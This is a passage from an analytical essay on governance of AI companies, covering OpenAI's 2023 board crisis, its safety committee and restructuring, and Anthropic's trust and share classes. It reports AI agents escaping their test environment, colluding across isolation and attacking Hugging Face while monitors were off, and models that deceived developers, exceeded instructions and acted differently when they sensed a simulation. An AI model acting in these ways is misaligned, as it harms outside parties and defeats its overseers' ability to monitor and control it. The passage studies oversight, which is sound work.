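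Testimony from three people who supported Altman's return suggests that devotion to him was not their only reason. Murati had just helped supply the case against him, but she backed him because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

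Three witnesses are too few to represent the more than 700 people who signed, many of whom surely admired Altman or wanted to sell their shares. But their accounts show that people who distrust a leader can still sign a letter supporting that leader. As more people signed to prevent a collapse, a collapse seemed more certain if the board refused.

Campbell's reasoning also explains why Toner's answer to the executives did not help the board. Even a director who would rather see a dangerous company close had a good reason to give in, because mostly the same people would probably have continued the work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

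### The review, Altman's reply and the verdict

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions but not a full report. According to the summary, WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm found that the dismissal followed a loss of trust between Altman and the directors and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

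Those last criticisms match what Sutskever later said under oath. The finding about safety is harder to interpret. Toner and McCauley said that they could not trust what Altman told them, not that one dangerous product had prompted their decision. A board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot oversee safety. The firm's statement that his conduct did not mandate removal also sets a higher standard than a board normally has to meet. Directors may replace a chief executive simply because they think someone else would serve the mission better.

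Another limitation of the review is that Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. If they had found against him, they would have faced the same staff and investors as their predecessors. This does not mean they were biased. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its quality. When the investigation ended, Taylor and Summers announced their full confidence in Altman, and he rejoined the board.

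At trial, Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also questioned Altman about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had a stake, including Helion and the chip maker Cerebras.

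On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Goldman reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk announced that he would appeal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on his allegations.

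OpenAI won the case, but a verdict for either side would have left the directors' accusations against Altman unresolved. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed a charity and enriched its leaders. The court heard about the dismissal as background and did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board.

### A captured board, or a mishandled dismissal

One reading of these events is that Altman had captured the board. Its members had the formal power to dismiss him, but he had the staff's loyalty, Microsoft's backing and control over what the directors learned. Sutskever's long wait for a majority and Toner's testimony that she was used to not being informed both fit this reading. So does the fact that three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman soon lost their seats.

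Yet a fully captured board would not have dismissed Altman. Four directors reached their own judgement of him and acted on it despite his fame and success. Tesla's directors, by contrast, would not even ask Musk how much time he would give the company.

On the other reading, the directors lost because they had a weak case and handled it badly. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, MacLellan (2023) gathered such criticism from governance experts during the crisis. They faulted the board for being small and inexperienced, for leaving out its own chair, for surprising its investors and for announcing the news on a Friday afternoon, when employees had no time to absorb it. One of them, the management scholar Jo-Ellen Pozner, thought the directors might have made the right decision and still undermined their goals by carrying it out so poorly.

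The directors kept their plans secret before the dismissal at least partly because of Altman's power, since warning Microsoft or the senior staff might have warned him too. Their silence afterwards is much harder to excuse. Once Altman was out, they had little to lose by explaining themselves, unless they were protecting their sources or feared a lawsuit. They could have described what had happened with ChatGPT, which several directors knew about first-hand, without relying on Murati's screenshots. They also had no successor whom the staff would follow, which Michels would have expected to matter more than the strength of their case.

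Platformer wrote on the Monday that the board could never have beaten a leader as popular as Altman, however well it explained itself. The later testimony makes this less certain. Murati, Sutskever and Campbell wanted the company to survive more than they wanted Altman, so they might have supported a credible successor if investors had promised to stay and the share sale had still gone ahead. That would have required them to change their expectations of what everyone else would do, but not their opinion of Altman.

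The two readings are therefore compatible. Altman had not captured the directors' judgement, but OpenAI depended so heavily on him, and on people who might follow him, that they had almost no room for error when they used their most important power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. They made several serious errors, and by the end of the weekend they still had the legal right to dismiss him but could no longer use it in practice, which is the position that defines capture. Altman did not create all of the pressure on the directors. Microsoft was protecting its investment, employees were protecting their shares and their work, and the board's silence left both to guess why it had dismissed him.

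The board's reversal was not necessarily right. Altman may have deserved to keep his job, and WilmerHale's summary gives some support to that view, but the summary came four months after he returned. Sutskever had shown his memo to no one at OpenAI outside the board, except perhaps Murati, so nearly all the employees who forced the directors to back down had never seen the case against Altman.

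## Safety oversight at OpenAI since 2023

OpenAI has closed several safety teams since Altman returned in November 2023. It has also given a board committee written authority to stop a model's release. In September 2026 it abandoned a release planned for October because the model did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend.

Most of the evidence on this period comes from OpenAI's announcements or from groups that campaigned against its restructuring, and both OpenAI and those groups are arguing for their own side. A few facts come from sworn testimony.

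### Computing power, teams and shares

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune (2024) describes an early paper in which the team worked on having one language model oversee another.

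OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so it could keep the promise even as the team's share of its total computing power shrank. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and had 500 two years later, the team's 20 units would be only 4% of the total.

The team apparently received less computing power than promised. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Press reports based on unnamed sources claimed that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never provided the promised amount. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Leike's complaint that safety had come to "take a back seat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever also left in May 2024, and OpenAI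 disbanded the team.

The team's reliance on OpenAI for computing power is a clear case of resource dependence, since it could hardly get so much anywhere else. But OpenAI has not published who turned down the team's requests or why. The refusals would fit a chief executive who wanted to weaken the team as well as one who needed the chips for paying customers.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, lists four safety teams that the company closed over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Its summary implies that all four closed after the restructuring, but Superalignment closed in the spring of 2024. When a team closes, its staff may continue the work elsewhere in the company, but there is no longer a team manager who can complain with some authority, as Leike did, or whom an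 oversight body can question.

The departures in May 2024 also drew attention to OpenAI's exit agreements. The news site Vox reported that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The agreements also barred signatories from revealing that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

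Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he had not known about the clause, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI similar powers and had his signature on them. The signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered those clauses. OpenAI dropped the policy and released most former employees from the promise.

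A threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. While the policy lasted, a safety researcher who resigned in protest risked losing most of their savings if they explained why. This made regulators and the public less likely to hear the reason, and the researcher might have hesitated to tell even a board member.

### Altman's seat on the safety committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after Leike and Sutskever left. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he would help review his own decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, when the board made it independent of management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

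Morck had recommended this kind of reform for boards in general, because people find it easier to object when the person in charge is absent. Altman remained a director and still ran the company whose staff supplied the committee's evidence, so the change gave the members more independence but no new source of information.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that on many other occasions, its requests for more information before its final review had also held up a model, and that nobody had pushed back.

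The committee has delayed models, which a fully captured committee would not have done. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or over what danger. A week's delay to a minor product would be little evidence that the committee could hold up a launch Altman badly wanted. His lack of pushback could mean that he accepts the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for a major sacrifice.

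### What OpenAI agreed with California

Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that OpenAI's structure made it hard to raise capital and pay staff in shares. The company first planned to separate its commercial arm from the nonprofit entirely, but dropped that plan in May 2025. That October, it completed a restructuring that turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

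The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy them to restructure. California agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments, and neither side can end that agreement alone. The restructuring made the committee's powers clearer. It also removed the cap on investors' profits, which had been as high as 100 times their investment, so investors now have more to lose from the committee's decisions.

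Under one of OpenAI's commitments, its directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security issues, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' interests against other people's. Suppose that a three-month delay would cost shareholders $2 billion and make a serious cyberattack less likely. OpenAI's directors may not count that loss as a reason against the delay. They could still argue that the mission needs the money, because without it OpenAI would fall behind less careful rivals.

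The agreement helps with some of the things an oversight body needs more than with others.

| Need | What the California Attorney General obtained | What remains uncertain or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Timely information | The company must give the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's view prevails in a dispute | The detailed contract is not public |
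| Formal authority | The committee gets an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions, and can halt a release | OpenAI has not published how it defines "safety and security" |
| Independence | The committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director may not sit on the company's board, and most company directors must be independent | The company's board decides which of its own members count as independent |
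| Ability to survive acting | The Foundation keeps control of appointments, and the attorney general gets 21 days' notice before it consents to weakening that control | Nothing deals with staff or investors leaving |

The last row matters most, because the old board had legal powers in 2023 and still lost when employees threatened to walk out. The agreement makes the Foundation's powers harder to take away, but it does not reduce the risk of a walkout if the Foundation uses them.

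### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's board has eleven members, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the board of the company the Foundation controls. If removing a company director takes a simple majority, the two who sit only on the Foundation's board would need four more votes, all from people who also sit on the company's board.

The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that, with so much overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Research on other companies owned by foundations gives her concern some support. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, such companies resist the profit motive better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers.

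Several directors have business ties as well. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip maker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls such deals "self-dealing". A stake in a supplier doesn't show that OpenAI paid too much, and Altman had stayed out of the board's vote on Helion. But directors who have their own business interests may be slower to question Altman's.

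California gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would not sit on the company's board, and the Delaware Department of Justice set a parallel condition. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

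The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment to the board was a public relations move, since it came soon after OpenAI's models had hacked another company. That may be partly true, but someone appointed to improve a company's image can still use the powers of the job. Christiano (2026) put his position on record in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, which will make it easier to judge whether OpenAI has co-opted him in Selznick's sense. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable, and he wants developers to slow down when necessary and share their evidence about danger. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

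Three months is too short to judge the result. It would be a bad sign if Christiano stopped making such criticisms and OpenAI neither slowed down nor published more.

### Who decides first

Altman or someone he designates makes the initial release decisions, which the committee then reviews. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets "OpenAI Leadership" reject the safeguards that the internal advisory group recommends.

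The committee has a release to stop only if Altman approves the model. It may then have to oppose a launch that he has already endorsed and the staff have begun to prepare. How hard this is depends on whether the model stays unreleased until the committee agrees or goes out unless the committee objects in time. The agreement with California mentions both a right of approval and a power to halt, but the contract that spells out the approval right is not public. Kolter's reference to a final review suggests that the committee sees at least some models before release.

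The company that decides whether to release a model is also the first to interpret the rules for releasing it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. According to Fortune (2026), the group replied that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

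The framework also had not specified adequate safeguards for "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level of danger. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, but a Critical model needs them even during development, so the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until those safeguards were specified. On 7 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

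OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which also addressed the safeguards the model needed. Not For Private Gain objects that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and was improvising standards it should have written earlier. In OpenAI's defence, it had slowed down before the rating was certain and had announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework. The public still doesn't know whether the committee approved the restart.

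California's law may also leave more oversight to the committee than it seems to. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law, but still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework omits several commitments, including the promise to stop development at the Critical level, and that the legal penalties are for breaking the new one. If Altman set aside a promise that appears only in the older framework, the committee might be the only body able to object.

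### What the committee may not have known

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened before any release. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and around 700 took part in the attack.

Staff had received several warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the cyber tests three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had announced the breach, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

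The committee could not have prevented the danger by halting a release, because the danger arose during testing. It also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but it could have used that authority only if someone had told its members about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. Altman may not have known about them either. If he didn't, the committee failed because it lacked information, not because anyone had captured it.

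Part-time directors need staff to find such problems for themselves, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Lack of money is an unlikely reason. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, and it planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, mostly on grants. One per cent of that spending, $10 million, would pay for a small team of testers. Tarn's committee had to ask the founder for its resources, but OpenAI's could ask the Foundation. If OpenAI's committee still has no staff of its own, the directors share the responsibility.

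Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and made its test environments more isolated, Fortune (2026) reported. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. Such a test can restrain the chief executive as well as the engineers, provided the chief executive cannot waive it.

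### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model showed high levels of deception. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model would also go beyond its instructions without checking back.

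The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. It came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for the decision but objects to leaving such decisions to a private company. Jackson also mentions a possible commercial benefit, since there were signs that investors were reacting badly to worries about the safety of AI models.

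OpenAI has not publicly said who decided to stop the release. Jain announced the reasons, but she may not have made the decision. The framework assigned it to Altman or his delegate, and Jackson describes it as "seemingly unilateral" on the company's part. No public evidence indicates that the committee ordered it. Management therefore most likely stopped the release itself, after its own tests.

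If so, the episode is good evidence that test results can stop a valuable product at OpenAI. But Altman may have made the decision himself, so it is weak evidence that anyone can overrule him, as an effective safety committee must be able to do when he wants to go ahead.

The committee may still have influenced the outcome if managers expected it to reject the model, an effect known as the "rule of anticipated reactions". Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier, and Kolter had already obtained two formal delays, so Altman had reason to expect hard questions. Establishing whether this happened would require knowing when the committee first saw the test results and whether management had approved the October launch before then.

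GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard that was not especially strict. On the day OpenAI shelved it, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had even created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI shelved only the one version of GPT-6.1 and planned to keep using its base model for later versions.

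### Who should control AI, in OpenAI's telling

In June 2023 Altman told an audience that the board could fire him and that this was important. Altman (2026) instead treated democratic processes as the main check on AI companies. *Our principles* argued that these processes should settle the key decisions about AI, which should be "not just made by AI labs", and mentioned the Foundation only as a source of resources for dealing with AI's risks. At the Musk trial, Taylor similarly called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the commercial company "ensures safety".

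These descriptions don't change the Foundation's legal powers, but they could make those powers harder to use. If employees think of the Foundation as a charity that gives away money, a director who halts a release will seem to be interfering in someone else's job. Democratic control would be a stronger check than any board, but most of it does not exist yet, whereas the safety committee does.

Altman repeated his warning about concentrated power in an August 2026 interview, saying he worried that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). In November, he and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent such concentration. This argument is in tension with OpenAI's charter, which still commits the company to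 stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. However, OpenAI is still open to slowing down, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it called for AI companies and governments to pace development together.

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed. In August 2025 it urged California to avoid rules that duplicated federal and European ones (OpenAI, 2025), and it lobbied against the state's AI safety law. A year later it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the request might be sincere but could also hinder competitors. OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face a month before the request, which the company could cite as new evidence for changing its position.

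In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages, and he accused the company of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's case in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind such groups. Calvin also co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, so that report comes partly from someone in a legal dispute with OpenAI.

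Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. OpenAI later closed his team and gave him another senior role. No public evidence connects these changes to his remark, but the remark shows that a senior employee thought open disagreement could harm his career.

In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily talk show popular with technology founders and investors, and promised it would stay editorially independent. The risk is that OpenAI's leaders will use the show to strengthen their own position, as Michels saw party leaders do with the newspapers they ran. The purchase alone doesn't show that they have done this. A fair test would be to compare how the show covers safety problems at OpenAI with how it covers similar problems at Anthropic or Google.

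### Capture or amoral drift

Many of these changes might have happened under any chief executive. Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift explains how a company can abandon a social purpose that most of its shareholders support. Suppose someone offers to buy a company to make it more profitable but more harmful. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $200 by selling. She would pay $1,000 to prevent the harm, but if her decision has only a one in 1,000 chance of settling the outcome, she may weigh the harm at just $1. She and the other shareholders therefore sell, so a board that wants to keep control abandons the purpose before a buyer can.

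The Foundation's control over appointments protects OpenAI from a takeover of this kind, but it doesn't remove the pressure from employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies depend on these groups to an unusual degree. On this account, the Superalignment team lost computing power because products needed it, and directors approve releases because staff and investors expect them.

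Two facts fit this explanation particularly well. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so at least some kinds of safety failure seen at OpenAI also occur under other leaders. And *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* explains that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause responds to competition, and a company could adopt one like it without a charismatic leader.

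Drift explains the directors' ties to Altman's personal investments less well, since pressure for profit gives a company no reason to favour suppliers in which its chief executive has a stake. A simple version of either theory has trouble explaining the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Drift would predict a release, unless investors were already so worried about safety that caution was profitable. Capture is compatible with the decision if Altman wanted the delay, because a captured committee would also follow a cautious leader.

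Pressure from investors and control by a leader call for nearly opposite remedies. Hart and Zingales suggest protecting a company's purpose by giving its founder extra votes or by entrenching a board like a charity's. Extra votes for Altman might help OpenAI resist its investors, but they would make him even harder to oppose. The most useful evidence about which problem OpenAI has would come from decisions on which Altman and the investors want different things.

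| What one would need to find out | Capture by Altman would predict | Amoral drift would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Who prevails when Altman and the investors disagree about a release | Altman | The investors |
| Who turned down requests for safety computing power, and when | Refusals follow disputes with Altman | Refusals follow demand from customers |
| The terms of contracts with companies he partly owns | Better for those companies than for similar suppliers | The same as for similar suppliers |
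| What happens at rivals under similar commercial pressure but different leaders | Their overseers keep more real authority | Their overseers lose it at about the same rate |
| What a new chief executive would change | The committee refuses more releases | The committee behaves much as before |

Based on the public evidence so far, drift explains more of OpenAI's record than capture does, though this is partly because evidence of commercial pressure is easier to find. Showing that directors deferred to Altman in particular would require minutes and emails. Kolter's two delays are also evidence that the committee still works. But no one has shown that it ever stopped a release that Altman was determined to make, which is where capture would matter most.

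## Who can overrule the leader at other AI companies

One way to distinguish capture from commercial pressure at OpenAI is to compare it with rivals that face the same pressure under different leaders. Outsiders see little of how those rivals' overseers behave, but they can read the companies' charters, prospectuses and safety frameworks. These documents determine who appoints and removes the overseers, who can dismiss the leader, who decides on a release, what the overseers are entitled to know, and who can change these rules. Anthropic's arrangements are intricate, while Elon Musk controls nearly all of these matters at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI.

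### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic (2026) announced that its stock market listing closed on 20 November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg notes that only one was for sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the rights of each class.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
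| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Almost nothing, though it earns the same share of profits as Class A |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders have a majority of the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats, so they can fill those three by themselves. The trust fills the other four, although one of those appointments needs further approval. The founders' majority is new, and selling more Class A shares will not dilute it. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company was asking its shareholders to approve that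 majority.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not control the founders' votes alone. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. While all seven founders remain, Amodei needs three of the other six to form a majority, and one of those six is his sister Daniela, the company's president. He also votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

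The board can dismiss Amodei by majority vote. The trust's four directors are a bare majority, so if the other three back him, dismissal requires all four of their votes. If each of the four is 80% likely to vote for dismissal and decides independently, the chance that all four do is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. The trust could replace a director who held out, but that would take time and warn everyone that a dismissal was coming.

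An empty board seat makes a bigger difference. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, so for more than four months the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account from 7 October, reports that the company's charter before the listing let the chief executive break ties. Amodei could therefore have settled an evenly split vote on delaying a model. His conflict of interest would have kept him from breaking a tie over his own job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway.

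### Who chooses the trustees

One of the trust's five places was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) explains that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put her there. The notice requirement doesn't give the founders a veto, but it does give them a chance to comment on the people who will oversee the board. Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister and deputy, also chairs the board, which therefore falls short of Morck's standard. The lead independent director is Reed Hastings of Netflix.

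Kevin Frazier, a law and AI specialist, told Stokel-Walker that handing such power to five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which could protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. It could do both, because founders who picked people for their commitment to safety would also have picked people who shared their view of it.

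Anthropic says the trust is meant to be independent, with members who have no financial stake and know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Critics question the members' expertise more than their honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board's own safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's equivalent has two AI researchers from outside the company's board. Theranos showed the danger of eminent directors depending on the founder to explain the product, though Narasimhan at least comes from an industry that must prove its products are safe before selling them.

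The trustees have no say in daily management or strategy. They can choose directors, give advice and, in some cases, approve a safety report. Anthropic's charter before the listing also required the company to warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* closes with a commentary by the trust. Readers could judge the trustees' independence by comparing these commentaries from year to year and checking whether the trustees ever criticise the company on something that matters.

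### Who can overrule the trust

The public could not read the trust's rules until shortly before Anthropic's listing. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, criticized the fact that the trust could block important decisions while its terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later.

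The rules limit who can enforce the agreement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the votes for a year, and they must keep that share until the case ends. The total excludes votes from the founders' special share and from any shares the trustees own. Amazon and Google, the two biggest outside investors, together own 28% of the company but hold non-voting shares, so their stakes would presumably not count. Class A, the voting shares, can make up at most about 72% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, 10% of Class A would cost around $100 billion. This leaves enforcement to the trustees, the company and the founders, who have separate rights. If the trustees and founders decided together to ignore the agreement, hardly anyone else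 could object in court.

Changing the arrangement requires the consent of several parties. Under the 2023 design, though, a large supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz concludes from the new prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

If that is right, it is the structure's most important feature for anyone worried about a charismatic leader. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to wreck the company to get Sam Altman back, whereas Anthropic's staff could help their founders prevail by voting. A vote would be far less destructive than a walkout, and employees who joined for the company's mission may protect it better than investors would. But voting would also give employees' loyalty to a leader legal force. The trust would be most likely to lose such a vote when the staff adore the leader and do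 not believe the warning, which is exactly when an oversight body most needs to hold out.

The founders' special share disappears once most of them have left. The board then divides into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder, and the trust becomes the strongest force in the company. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and describes the later provisions as a way to keep "long-term flexibility". It declined to comment further to Reuters. Even if its description of the present founders is accurate, the trust gains most of its real authority only after most of the founders it was set up to oversee have left.

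### Anthropic's release decisions

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make release decisions. Together they judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plan that follows from it can go ahead. In 2024, co-founder Jared Kaplan replaced another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer.

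The one exception is a report whose case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a danger that other companies already pose. Both the board and the trust must explicitly approve such a report. This check is well placed, because "our rivals are doing it anyway" is the excuse that competition makes most tempting. But the requirement leaves open who decides whether a report relies *heavily* on the argument. If the chief executive does, he also decides whether the trustees get a vote, which is the sort of control over the agenda that Bachrach and Baratz described. Sharma similarly asks who makes sure the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds.

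When Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023, it committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. In May 2025, days before a major release, it narrowed the list of insiders its security had to be able to stop. In February 2026, TIME reported, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Kaplan said that stopping would help nobody while competitors carried on. The new version relies more on published risk reports. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as taking a similar position, that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

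The argument has some merit, since a careful company that stops loses its influence over the others. But it would also suit a company under commercial pressure, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, so amoral drift explains the change at least as well as the founders' hold over their overseers does. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could give their views but could not veto a change. Judging whether the consultation was meaningful would require a record of what the trustees asked and what new evidence they received.

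Anthropic can at least afford to wait. Sharma suggests that boards test whether their company could survive a 90-day delay. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual payments for the year after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, or about $17 billion per 90 days if they fall evenly. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a private share sale. A delay could still put funding at risk, because Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, although nobody has shown that a supplier has used such a term to push for a release. The listing also removes one source of pressure that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023. Once employees can sell their shares on the open market, dismissing the leader may lower the price, but their chance to sell no longer depends on a single sale that the dismissal could cancel.

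### Google DeepMind and the board nobody saw

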